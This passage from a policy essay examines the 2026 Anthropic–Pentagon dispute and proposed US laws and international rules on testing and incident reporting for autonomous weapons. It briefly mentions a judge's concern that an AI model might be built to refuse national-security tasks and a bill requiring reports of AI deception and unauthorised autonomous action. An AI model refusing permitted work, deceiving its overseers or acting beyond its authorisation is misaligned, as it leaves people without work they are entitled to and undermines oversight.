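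Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive explained why on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought it incompatible with democratic values, however well the software worked.

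Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. He formally applied the label in early March, under two separate laws.

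Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures temporarily in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.
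- In Washington, the federal appeals court reviewed the label under the second law and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and exclude it from defence work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

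### Whether a company should decide

The government's supporters argue that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company's owners could change its limits at any time. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, that armed forces face uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses. A senior Pentagon official said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions, but such calls would be impractical during a missile attack.

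Anthropic replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company was only declining to sell its product for two purposes. It knew how its models failed and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

The argument about elected leaders is strong against a supplier that could interfere during an operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Katsas's concern about design makes more sense for future versions, which the company could train to refuse certain tasks. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and could check for refusals then.

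Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. So one company's refusal may change only whose software goes into the weapon. Many autonomous weapons, like the Russian drones with their cheap computers, don't need a model like Claude anyway.

The dispute produced very little evidence about safety. Amodei's statement gives no error rate, and the Pentagon has published none. The limit on weapons was only a promise in a contract, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do. A supplier in that position has to trust the buyer to keep its product out of weapons, and it cannot compile a safety record.

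A supplier could make its permission conditional on a safety record. Anthropic, for example, might have agreed to a particular use once independent testers had shown an error rate below a set limit. This would have suited an objection to what "today's" models could do, since better models might overcome it. However, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the Washington ruling exposes businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A smaller supplier facing that risk would need a lot of courage to ask for test results.

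### Legislatures and allies

Congress can demand evidence from the Pentagon more directly than any supplier can, because it controls the Pentagon's budget. In the 1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel working for the defense secretary, complained that the Army was making tests of its Bradley troop carrier too easy. Congress ordered more realistic tests, and in 1986 it required live-fire tests of major weapons before full production. The Army later added armour to the Bradley and changed its ammunition storage.

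Congress already receives some information about autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes two requirements. The defense secretary must tell the defense committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it. He must also send them a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Lawmakers can use such a report to decide which weapons to ask about, but it won't include how often those weapons attack the wrong target unless they request that too.

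The weakness is political. The people on the Bradley were American soldiers with families who voted, and foreign farmers have no representative in Congress.

Allies have some power as buyers. A government can refuse to pay for a drone until the seller hands over its failure data, and most American allies must review a weapon themselves before using it. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the F-35 fighter programme unless the United States shared the technology needed to operate the aircraft independently, and the two governments reached an agreement that December. Britain was a major partner, though, and wanted control of its aircraft more than a record of their failures. A small country that urgently needs air defences will probably buy them even if the seller withholds the failure data.

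### What "combat-proven" proves

Arms companies often advertise weapons as "combat-proven". At most, this means an armed force used the weapon in battle and was satisfied with the result. Suppose two drones have each made 1,200 attacks and destroyed 900 targets, but one hit 3 farmhouses by mistake and the other hit 60. Both companies can truthfully advertise a 75% success rate without mentioning the farmhouses.

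Even the success rate may be wrong. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged. The Army later put its success at about 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel. In 1992, GAO's auditors found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead. The true figure could have been higher, but the Army had not collected the data to show it. American commanders had decided not to use portable data recorders because they feared the devices might shut Patriot down.

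Patriot was already combat-proven when it went to Iraq in 2003 and shot down two friendly aircraft. Its use in an earlier war had provided little evidence about that danger.

GAO auditors have a legal right to see government records, and many have security clearances. As their work on Patriot shows, they can tell Congress when a celebrated number has little evidence behind it. But they cannot force the Pentagon to follow their advice, and they cannot audit data that nobody collected.

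### Investigators on the ground

Journalists can sometimes collect missing data themselves. In 2017 Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in The New York Times Magazine on their visits to the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian. The American-led coalition's own figures implied about one in 157. Khan and Gopal could calculate a rate, which most war reporters cannot do, because they also counted strikes that had killed no civilians.

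The same method would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Villagers can say when a drone hit a house and who died, but they seldom know whether a person or software chose the target. Reporters would need wreckage, a leak or the army's records to find out.

### What needs to stay secret

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some failure data secret. If a ministry revealed that its drones mistakenly attack lorries carrying steel pipes, the enemy would put out more of these lorries as decoys. Even the total number of flights could help an enemy estimate how many drones are left, and a high failure rate might encourage an attack.

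These risks depend on how detailed and how recent the information is. Last year's count of mistaken attacks is much less useful to an enemy than the images that fooled the software, and the count loses value once engineers replace that software. The enemy also learns about failures firsthand. When a drone dives into a fake gun, the soldiers who built the fake usually know before the drone's owner does.

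Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. Judges still use the case when they decide whether the government may withhold evidence, so it could block a lawsuit that had overcome every other barrier.

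A better arrangement would let independent people with security clearances see the evidence. The United States already does this for the factories and laboratories that make its nuclear weapons. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board outside the Department of Energy, which runs those sites. The board's staff can examine classified work. The board cannot close a site, but it publishes safety recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, which makes a danger more awkward to ignore.

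A similar board for autonomous weapons could see each drone's full record and publish only whether its error rate was below the approved limit. The enemy would learn little from that. The public would have to trust the board's judgement, so its members would need a budget and terms of office that the defence ministry did not control. The members would also need reports from journalists and people near the strikes, because an army cannot record mistakes it does not notice.

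A formal right to see records may not be enough, so reviewers need the right to search the archives themselves. In 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government admitted its role only in 2019, after journalists had exposed it. An independent commission spent years on the case and in January 2025 criticised the defence ministry for, among other things, relying on American intelligence it could not check. A few weeks later, the ministry found video of the strike that it had said no longer existed.

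## National laws that would require testing and incident records

The Pentagon can change or waive most of its rules on autonomous weapons because they are its own policy. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, for example, can set aside any requirement that is not in a statute. Congress could stop the board from waiving the testing rules by writing them into law, and in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would do so. The bill would also require the Pentagon to keep a central file of failures and near misses. But it exempts many of the weapons that armed forces use most, and it does not require the exposure figures needed to make the file a safety record.

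### What the Coons-Reed bill would require

Much of the committee's text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. They took many of its requirements from Directive 3000.09 and extended them to other military AI.

The Coons-Reed bill sorts weapons into two levels by the risk they pose to life or safety if they fail to act as designed. Level 1 covers little or no risk, and Level 2 covers moderate to high risk. The imaginary artillery-hunting drone would be Level 2, as would almost anything that fires live ammunition near people. No other clause of the bill refers to the levels, so they make no difference to how the Pentagon tests a weapon.

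An official would have to approve each weapon twice. What the bill calls "verification" is closer to certification, because the official judges whether other people's evidence is good enough. Before prototyping or formal development, the under secretary for research and engineering would check the drone's design and test plan and confirm that lawyers had completed a preliminary review, much as the directive already requires. The standard for the tests would have to match the harm an unintended engagement could do. This principle is sensible, but the bill doesn't set a numerical standard or require anyone else to set one.

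The under secretary would check the drone again before fielding, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to agree at each stage, so the bill would make approval easier in this respect. The bill also leaves test results off the list of things to confirm before fielding. A separate clause makes the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", whichever purchasing route the army used. It would be safer to bar the under secretary from approving the drone until the test office had reported its results.

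Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If the brigade received a new target recogniser every month, 36 versions could fly under one approval. The bill requires appropriate testing after every change, but the test office would have a lot of discretion over what is appropriate. The office could order a new operational test of the whole system after a change to the "state transition matrix", which lists a system's modes and what moves it from one to another. The drone's modes might be searching, diving and landing. Retraining the recogniser would change what the drone dives at but not the list of modes, so one of the riskiest kinds of update might not trigger a full retest.

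The under secretary could also waive the updated legal review, though not the tests, for a weapon used in a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The bill describes the waiver as temporary but allows it to last more than a year and sets no upper limit. The preliminary review takes place before anyone has built the weapon, so lawyers would first see how often it attacks the wrong target during the updated review. A waiver could delay that until after the war.

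### Weapons that nobody watches

The Coons-Reed bill generally requires people to monitor autonomous weapons and to be able to switch them off. A drone without a radio link could not comply, so the bill makes an exception for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The defense secretary would have to complete the normal review and find the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. The secretary would then notify the four congressional defense committees and wait 30 days. Any of the committees could block the exception by objecting.

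The best evidence for such a finding would be the error rates of both kinds of weapon in the same places. But the unmonitored drone would have no record of real use, because using it would require the exception.

A more practical source is the log of a supervised version of the same drone. Suppose operators watch it begin 2,000 attacks and stop 12 of them. Investigators later find that 9 of the 12 were heading for the wrong object and 3 for real guns. The operators also fail to stop 4 other attacks on the wrong object. Without them, the drone would have made

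9 + 4 = 13 mistakes in 2,000 attacks, or 0.65%

With operators supervising it, the system made 4 unintended engagements, or 0.2%. The log is therefore evidence against the exception. If operators can stop attacks but not start them, they cannot add unintended engagements, so the supervised version will never look worse by this measure.

The secretary would have to rely on other kinds of harm. The three guns that survived may have later shelled somebody. An enemy can jam a radio link, trace it to the operator, or use it to break into the drone. In some places, these dangers may outweigh the mistakes that supervision prevents. But the bill does not define "safer", so the secretary could count the danger to operators and give little weight to the danger to farmers. The secretary could also compare a new unmonitored drone with an older supervised one that makes more mistakes for unrelated reasons.

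The committees might be unable to tell, because the bill requires the secretary to notify them of the intended use but not to send them the comparison. Their power to object may also be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision without passing new legislation. A refusal by Congress to fund the weapon until the committees had received the data would be easier to defend in court.

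Read literally, the exception would also free the least supervised weapons from the bill's retesting rules, because the test office's duties cover only weapons subject to the bill's general policy, and excepted weapons are not. The drafters may not have intended this, and the retesting rules in Directive 3000.09 would still apply.

### The Senate committee's version

Each year Congress passes a defence authorisation act, which sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft for 2027 on June 10, by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted a text that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, with substantial parts of another bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's text, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), differs from the Coons-Reed bill in several ways that affect evidence:

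| | Coons-Reed bill | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous weapons and military AI in general | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting |
| Tests for Level 1 weapons | Same as for Level 2 | Only those relevant to the weapon's use |
| Unmonitored weapons | Exempt if the secretary finds them safer and no committee objects | No special exception |
| Emergencies | Official may waive the updated legal review | Nothing in the section prevents rapid deployment |
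| Incident repository | None | Covers failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The committee may have made unmonitored weapons easier to field by removing the exception for them. Its text requires weapons to allow supervision only "when appropriate given system design", and a company could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone designed without a radio link. The secretary would no longer have to compare such a drone with a supervised one. But another clause still requires personnel to monitor deployed weapons consistently, so the text can be read either way.

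The emergency clause is also broader than the waiver it replaced. It protects the rapid development and deployment of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war. It could be read narrowly as a reminder that the section does not ban any weapon. But an official in a hurry could treat it as permission to skip tests during a war, when mistakes are most likely to kill people.

The committee strengthened the rules on records by adopting a requirement from Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Weapons would have to keep data on how they selected targets and what their operators did, so that reviewers could reconstruct an attack afterwards. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives the makers of one-way drones an obvious excuse not to comply. Another section of the committee's bill would make contractors list the AI models in their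 products, including each model's version, training data and performance.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, supports the committee's text. The group's president, Brad Carson, calls the provisions "initial steps" in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

### The House bill and the rival proposals

Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a House of Representatives draft that would let Pentagon staff and contractors report cases in which AI causes unintended harm or "could foreseeably cause" it. They could also report weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. An engineer who discovered that the recogniser confused harvesters with guns could therefore report it before the drone flew. The Senate text does not mention contractors and concentrates on incidents that have already happened.

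The House programme would cover military AI in general, so reports about weapons might be hard to find among complaints about office software. The bill the House committee approved also included a plan to put AI models into service faster, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that a separate amendment would update Pentagon policy on decision-support systems, meaning AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force.

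Two other Senate bills treat testing or reporting differently. Senator Adam Schiff's *S. 4697* (2026) would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill (2026) would require incident reports to the Pentagon, including reports of deception and unauthorised autonomous action that nobody had previously disclosed. This requirement would be most useful for general-purpose models, whose developers may discover such behaviour long before a soldier does.

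None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The House also attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, which makes agreement with the Senate harder. On July 14, a Senate motion to move towards debate on the committee's version got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Supporters made another motion on July 27, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Lobbyists were still trying to influence the bill in October, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again.

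### A harvester in the repository

An imaginary near miss shows what the Senate's repository could do. Suppose a brigade flies a version of the artillery-hunting drone that sends video to an operator. One August morning, it dives towards a combine harvester. The operator, a sergeant, presses the stop button three seconds before impact, and the drone climbs away, perhaps without the farmer ever knowing what happened.

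The incident belongs in the repository because the committee's text covers cases in which a weapon selects a target its commander did not intend, even if it never completes the attack. The text leaves the reporting procedure to the defense secretary, but the sergeant or her unit would probably file the report. The text also calls for a way to let operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal. If the drone kept the required records, analysts could see the image it misidentified, the software version and when the sergeant stopped it.

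The analysts would look for similar reports and send their findings to other parts of the Pentagon. Other brigades might stop flying over fields at harvest time. Engineers could add harvesters to the training images, and the test office could order new trials. But the text doesn't require anyone to ground the drone, however many reports arrive. By contrast, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could bar Waymo from freeways before anyone had been hurt.

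Neither the farmer nor an allied army that had bought the same drone would have a right to see the report. Congress would receive a yearly report on how the Pentagon was carrying out the law, but that report might not mention harvesters and could be late. Elsewhere in the same bill, the committee would withhold a quarter of the travel budget for the defense secretary's office until the secretary sent several documents, including a report overdue since December 2024. Congress could use the same method to obtain failure data.

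The repository would also need exposure figures, which the text does not require. Even with them, a count of reports could mislead. Suppose the Pentagon receives 12 near-miss reports about harvesters in a year. If units report one near miss in four, about 48 occurred. If the sergeant's report leads to a quick repair, other operators may start reporting half of their near misses, and the count will double even though the drone is no worse.

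Near misses are hardest to find when nobody is watching. If the drone had been flying without a radio link, it would have hit the harvester, and the brigade might have recorded the harvester as a destroyed gun. Drones that return could provide some of the missing evidence, because their memories could show which objects the software almost selected as targets. In the earlier example, the brigade logged 4,000 flights and 1,200 attacks, so up to 2,800 flights ended with the drone landing without attacking. If harvesters repeatedly scored just below the threshold for an attack, engineers would have a warning before any drone hit one.

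### What the Pentagon could copy from aviation

The committee's text would require the Pentagon to model the repository on aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. The best-known American system began after a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington in December 1974 and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

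In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA staff remove the names, warn the people who can fix urgent hazards, and put many of the reports in a public database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

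NASA's role matters because NASA does not punish pilots. The Pentagon would run the weapons repository itself, so the sergeant would be reporting to the organisation that decides her next promotion. The committee's protection against reprisals would help, though less than an office outside her chain of command. The American armed forces already do something similar after aircraft accidents. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate inquiry deals with blame.

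Other parts of the model fit weapons less well. Pilots have a strong reason to report hazards because the next crash could kill them, but a drone operator is much safer than the farmer and may not want to lose a useful weapon. The public database would also be hard to replicate for weapons, since an enemy could search it for decoys that work.

Even in aviation, voluntary reports do not show how often something goes wrong, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Many airlines therefore analyse recordings from ordinary flights, which can reveal an unstable landing that the crew did not mention. Checking the data stored on drones that landed without attacking could likewise reveal unreported incidents.

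### Certification and staged licences

Cummings, the engineer who studied the self-driving car crashes, has proposed "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons. The name is a reply to "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners and diplomats use for keeping people in charge of attacks. She argues that people often make poor decisions when they have little time and incomplete information. Human judgement may therefore be more useful before a weapon is used, when experts can examine test results and decide whether it does better than people would in the same conditions.

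The Tornado shootdown supports her view, since the Patriot crew had little time to decide. But she also found that developers had not anticipated most of the car crashes she studied. Experts who certified a weapon before its first use would probably miss some of its failures too, which is a reason not to rely on a single certificate.

A staged licence would deal with this by allowing wider use only as evidence accumulates. Simpson and Müller want governments to license autonomous weapons, and *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends fielding them gradually. For the imaginary drone, the two ideas could be combined like this:

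| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed for the next stage | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silent running over steppe, unable to fire | 3,000 target choices without a mistake | 0.1% |
| 2 | Attacks on empty steppe, with an operator who can stop them | 600 attacks without a mistake | 0.5% |
| 3 | Attacks over farmland, with an operator who can stop them | 1,500 attacks without a mistake | 0.2% |
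| 4 | Attacks over farmland without an operator | Continued record, or the licence lapses | Depends on the record |

The bounds come from the rule of three. An attack on the wrong object counts as a mistake even if the operator stops it, because at stage 4 no operator could do so. A brigade that makes 1,200 attacks a year would finish stage 2 in six months and stage 3 in another 15 months. Five such brigades together could finish stage 3 in three months.

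Even a drone that averages one mistake in 2,000 attacks has about a 74% chance of completing stage 2 without a mistake and a 47% chance of completing stage 3 without one. A single mistake should therefore lead to an investigation and a longer trial, not automatically to a ban.

The greater weakness is that results from one stage may not predict how the drone will behave in the next. Even 600 perfect attacks on an empty steppe would not show what the drone would do around harvesters on farmland in August. The army could reduce this gap by running the software silently over farmland while the armed drones were still at stage 2. After an update, engineers could also replay images from earlier attacks to check whether the new software chose the same targets. The replay would catch new mistakes in old scenes, but the stored images would not include the enemy's next decoy, so the drone would still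 have to go back a stage if the target recogniser had changed.

Neither the Coons-Reed bill nor the committee's text creates such a licence, but under either one an official could approve the drone for a limited use, such as to hunt guns on empty steppe, and require a new approval before it flew near farms.

### Delay, secrecy, testers and exemptions

A law that requires two approvals and repeated trials would delay some weapons. That is a serious objection to full operational tests of a cheap drone that the enemy will learn to defeat within months, but a weak one to incident reports. The sergeant might spend an hour on her report without delaying any launches, and it could prevent several from being wasted on harvesters. A staged licence also allows limited use earlier than a rule that requires all the evidence in advance. More test sites would help as well, and the House Armed Services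 Committee has proposed regional test hubs and a central list of government, university and company facilities.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to a central repository than to scattered records, because a spy who broke into the repository could learn the weaknesses of every American autonomous weapon at once. The committee's text requires the Pentagon to protect classified information, but the Pentagon should also store the most sensitive details separately. Most analysts need to know that the drone mistook farm vehicles for guns, but only its engineers need the images. Without a central repository, an enemy who had found a flaw at the front might understand it better than a nearby American brigade.

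The test office, which had only 45 posts in September 2025 after Hegseth's cuts, may not have enough people for its new duties. If the law covered 40 weapons and AI tools, each with a monthly software update, the office would have to consider 480 updates a year, or more than ten for every post. The committee's text lets the office's director delegate the work, but the most likely substitutes belong to the armed services that want the weapons. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) quotes a Senate staffer as saying that the new drone command would also get "some test and evaluation authorities". The command could provide more testers, but it would have the same conflict of interest. Congress would have to fund independent testers for the duty to have much effect.

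The exemptions are the most serious problem. Like the Coons-Reed bill, the committee's text exempts operator-supervised weapons, such as missile defences, that intercept sudden or mass attacks. Patriot would probably qualify. Directive 3000.09 excuses some of these weapons from the senior review but still requires tests. The committee's exemption would put them outside the new testing law, so a future defense secretary could relax their tests by changing Pentagon policy.

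The committee also exempts weapons that guide themselves to a target an operator has individually chosen. That is reasonable, because a person has picked the specific tank or gun. But its definition of an autonomous weapon leaves a wider gap by excluding weapons that would count as autonomous solely because they use "autonomous terminal guidance" to find and track a "target class" that a person designated.

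The imaginary drone's operator designates a class of target, self-propelled guns, and the software picks the individual gun. Its manufacturer could argue that the law does not apply. A critic could reply that terminal guidance normally means the last stretch of an attack, not a forty-minute search. That reply would be less convincing for a drone like those that attacked the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, which fly to a chosen place before the software looks for a propane tank. Congress could close the gap by limiting the exclusion to targets that a person has individually chosen, as the committee's own exemption does.

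It is also unclear whether the repository would cover missile defences. The exemptions do not mention them, but the section applies only to "lethal" autonomous weapons and does not define that word. If the Pentagon decided that a weapon built to destroy missiles and aircraft was not lethal, the repository would leave out failures like the Patriot system's in 2003.

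## International rules: failure-rate limits, treaty talks and incident reporting

An international agreement could set one standard for several armies, whereas a US law could not have stopped the Russian drones that attacked the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Governments have already adopted reliability limits for mines and cluster munitions. Those weapons fail in simpler ways than targeting software does, but tests still poorly predicted how often they would fail in war.

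### One mine in a thousand

Aircraft and artillery can scatter anti-personnel mines over a wide area, where they may kill people long after the fighting ends. In 1996 governments set two limits for scattered mines in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm:

- No more than 10% of the mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
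- No more than 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

To meet the second limit, each mine needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10% of mines and the backup fails in 1% of those, the share that stays dangerous is

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to test 3,000 mines and find them all harmless after 120 days to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 is still dangerous. That is feasible, because mines are cheap and can be tested without an enemy.

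The protocol's failure-rate limits are weaker than they look. Mines only have to be "designed and constructed" to meet them, so a higher failure rate in the field doesn't prove a violation. States report once a year on what they have done to comply, but no inspectors check the reports.

The 1991 Gulf War shows why claimed failure rates need checking. The Pentagon claimed that no more than about 1 in 10,000 of its self-destructing mines would be duds. American forces used about 118,000, so at most about 12 should have been duds. In 2002 GAO auditors reported that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 in one of Kuwait's seven sectors. Many of those duds may no longer have worked as mines, but the count is still hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's figure.

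### The 1% limit on American cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, or submunitions. Those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that, after 2018, American forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded across the range of conditions in which the forces expected to use them. The armed services had ten years to replace their stocks.

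The Pentagon did not replace the old munitions in time. In November 2017 the deputy defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, removed the deadline without setting a new one and let commanders keep using the old munitions until the Pentagon had enough better ones. The Pentagon argued that it needed the old stocks for a major war, and it kept a reliability standard only for new purchases.

Congress had separately barred the export of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%. President Biden had to waive that restriction to send some to Ukraine in 2023. The Pentagon said their failure rate was no higher than 2.35%, citing five tests, but did not publish the test reports. The law forced the president to take responsibility for the exception, whereas Shanahan could end the Pentagon's own limit with a memo.

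### The M85 in Lebanon

The Israeli M85 submunition was supposed to show that cluster munitions could be reliable enough to keep. It had a self-destruct fuze to destroy it if it did not explode on impact. The manufacturer claimed that only 0.06% became dangerous duds, while armies that bought it usually cited test failure rates of about 1% or 2%.

Israel fired M85 submunitions into southern Lebanon during the 2006 war. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites for the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) reported that about 10% of the submunitions had failed, even in the version with a self-destruct fuze. One type of shell carried 49 submunitions, so a thousand such shells would leave 490 duds at a failure rate of 1% and 4,900 at 10%.

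Testers had usually fired the M85 onto flat, open ground, but in Lebanon it fell on slopes, soft soil, trees and buildings. The self-destruct backup also depended on the main fuze, because a submunition that had not armed properly could not destroy itself. The two mechanisms could therefore fail together, whereas the multiplication in the mines example assumes that failures are independent.

Norway began talks on a cluster munitions treaty in February 2007, outside the CCW. Several governments, including Britain's, wanted to exempt munitions with self-destruct fuzes or low failure rates, and the M85 was their best example. The Lebanon study, published that December, made the exemption very hard to defend. In May 2008 more than 100 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which has no failure-rate exemption, and Britain gave up its M85s.

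The negotiators instead exempted a few munitions based on their design. An exempt munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without relying on anyone's test results.

Each exempt submunition must also be able to detect and engage a single target. Germany's SMArt 155 shell, for example, releases two submunitions that descend by parachute and search the ground for vehicles. They may count as autonomous weapons, although the gunner chooses the small area they search. The treaty sets no limit on how often they may pick the wrong vehicle.

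### What carries over to software

Time limits carry over best. The imaginary artillery-hunting drone is supposed to land after forty minutes. A treaty could require that no more than 1 in 1,000 drones still be able to attack after an hour, with a separate timer that disarms the warhead as a backup. Testers could check this by flying 3,000 drones with dummy warheads. The timer would work the same way whether a drone flew over a harvester or a plywood gun.

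A limit on attacks against the wrong object is much harder to test. The M85 submunition's failure rate in Lebanon was about ten times the usual test figure and more than 150 times the manufacturer's. Governments therefore couldn't simply demand a tenfold safety margin in tests. An enemy can also learn how to fool a drone, a problem that didn't affect the M85.

Failures of autonomous weapons are harder to count than those of cluster munitions. An unexploded submunition lies where it fell, often with markings that identify it, so investigators could estimate the failure rate of Israel's M85 submunition without access to Israeli military files. To count drone failures, they would usually need the army's records as well as the wreckage.

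### Three years of drafting in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The treaty's 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker.

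The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of December 18, 2025) says states "should" test autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations. It also calls for a way to deactivate each weapon in time, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism. Unlike the mines protocol, it sets no numerical limit on how often those mechanisms may fail.

The draft is firmer about incidents. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report them, but the requirement covers only incidents that may involve a violation of the law of war. A drone almost hitting a harvester would probably not count. Other states would have no right to see the reports.

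By June 2026, the Dutch chair had added a requirement that autonomous weapons be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had argued in March that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without these qualities. Traceability matters most for a safety record. At the final session, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined it as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

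Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it, and Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended engagements.

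The objection has some force because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on "unpredictable" weapons needs a threshold. But governments could have answered it by adopting definitions or a maximum error rate. On September 3 the chair tried to clarify the terms, according to a transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Switzerland called the revised text the minimum basis for further work and warned against more deletions. The report the group adopted the next day omitted all four terms.

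Hankyoreh 21 compared the June draft with the final report and found other changes:

| Subject | June draft | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | Removed |
| Number of attacks a weapon can make by itself | States should limit it | Removed |
| Changes that affect how a weapon identifies and attacks targets | New legal review | Removed |
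| Weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States should not make or acquire them | Removed |

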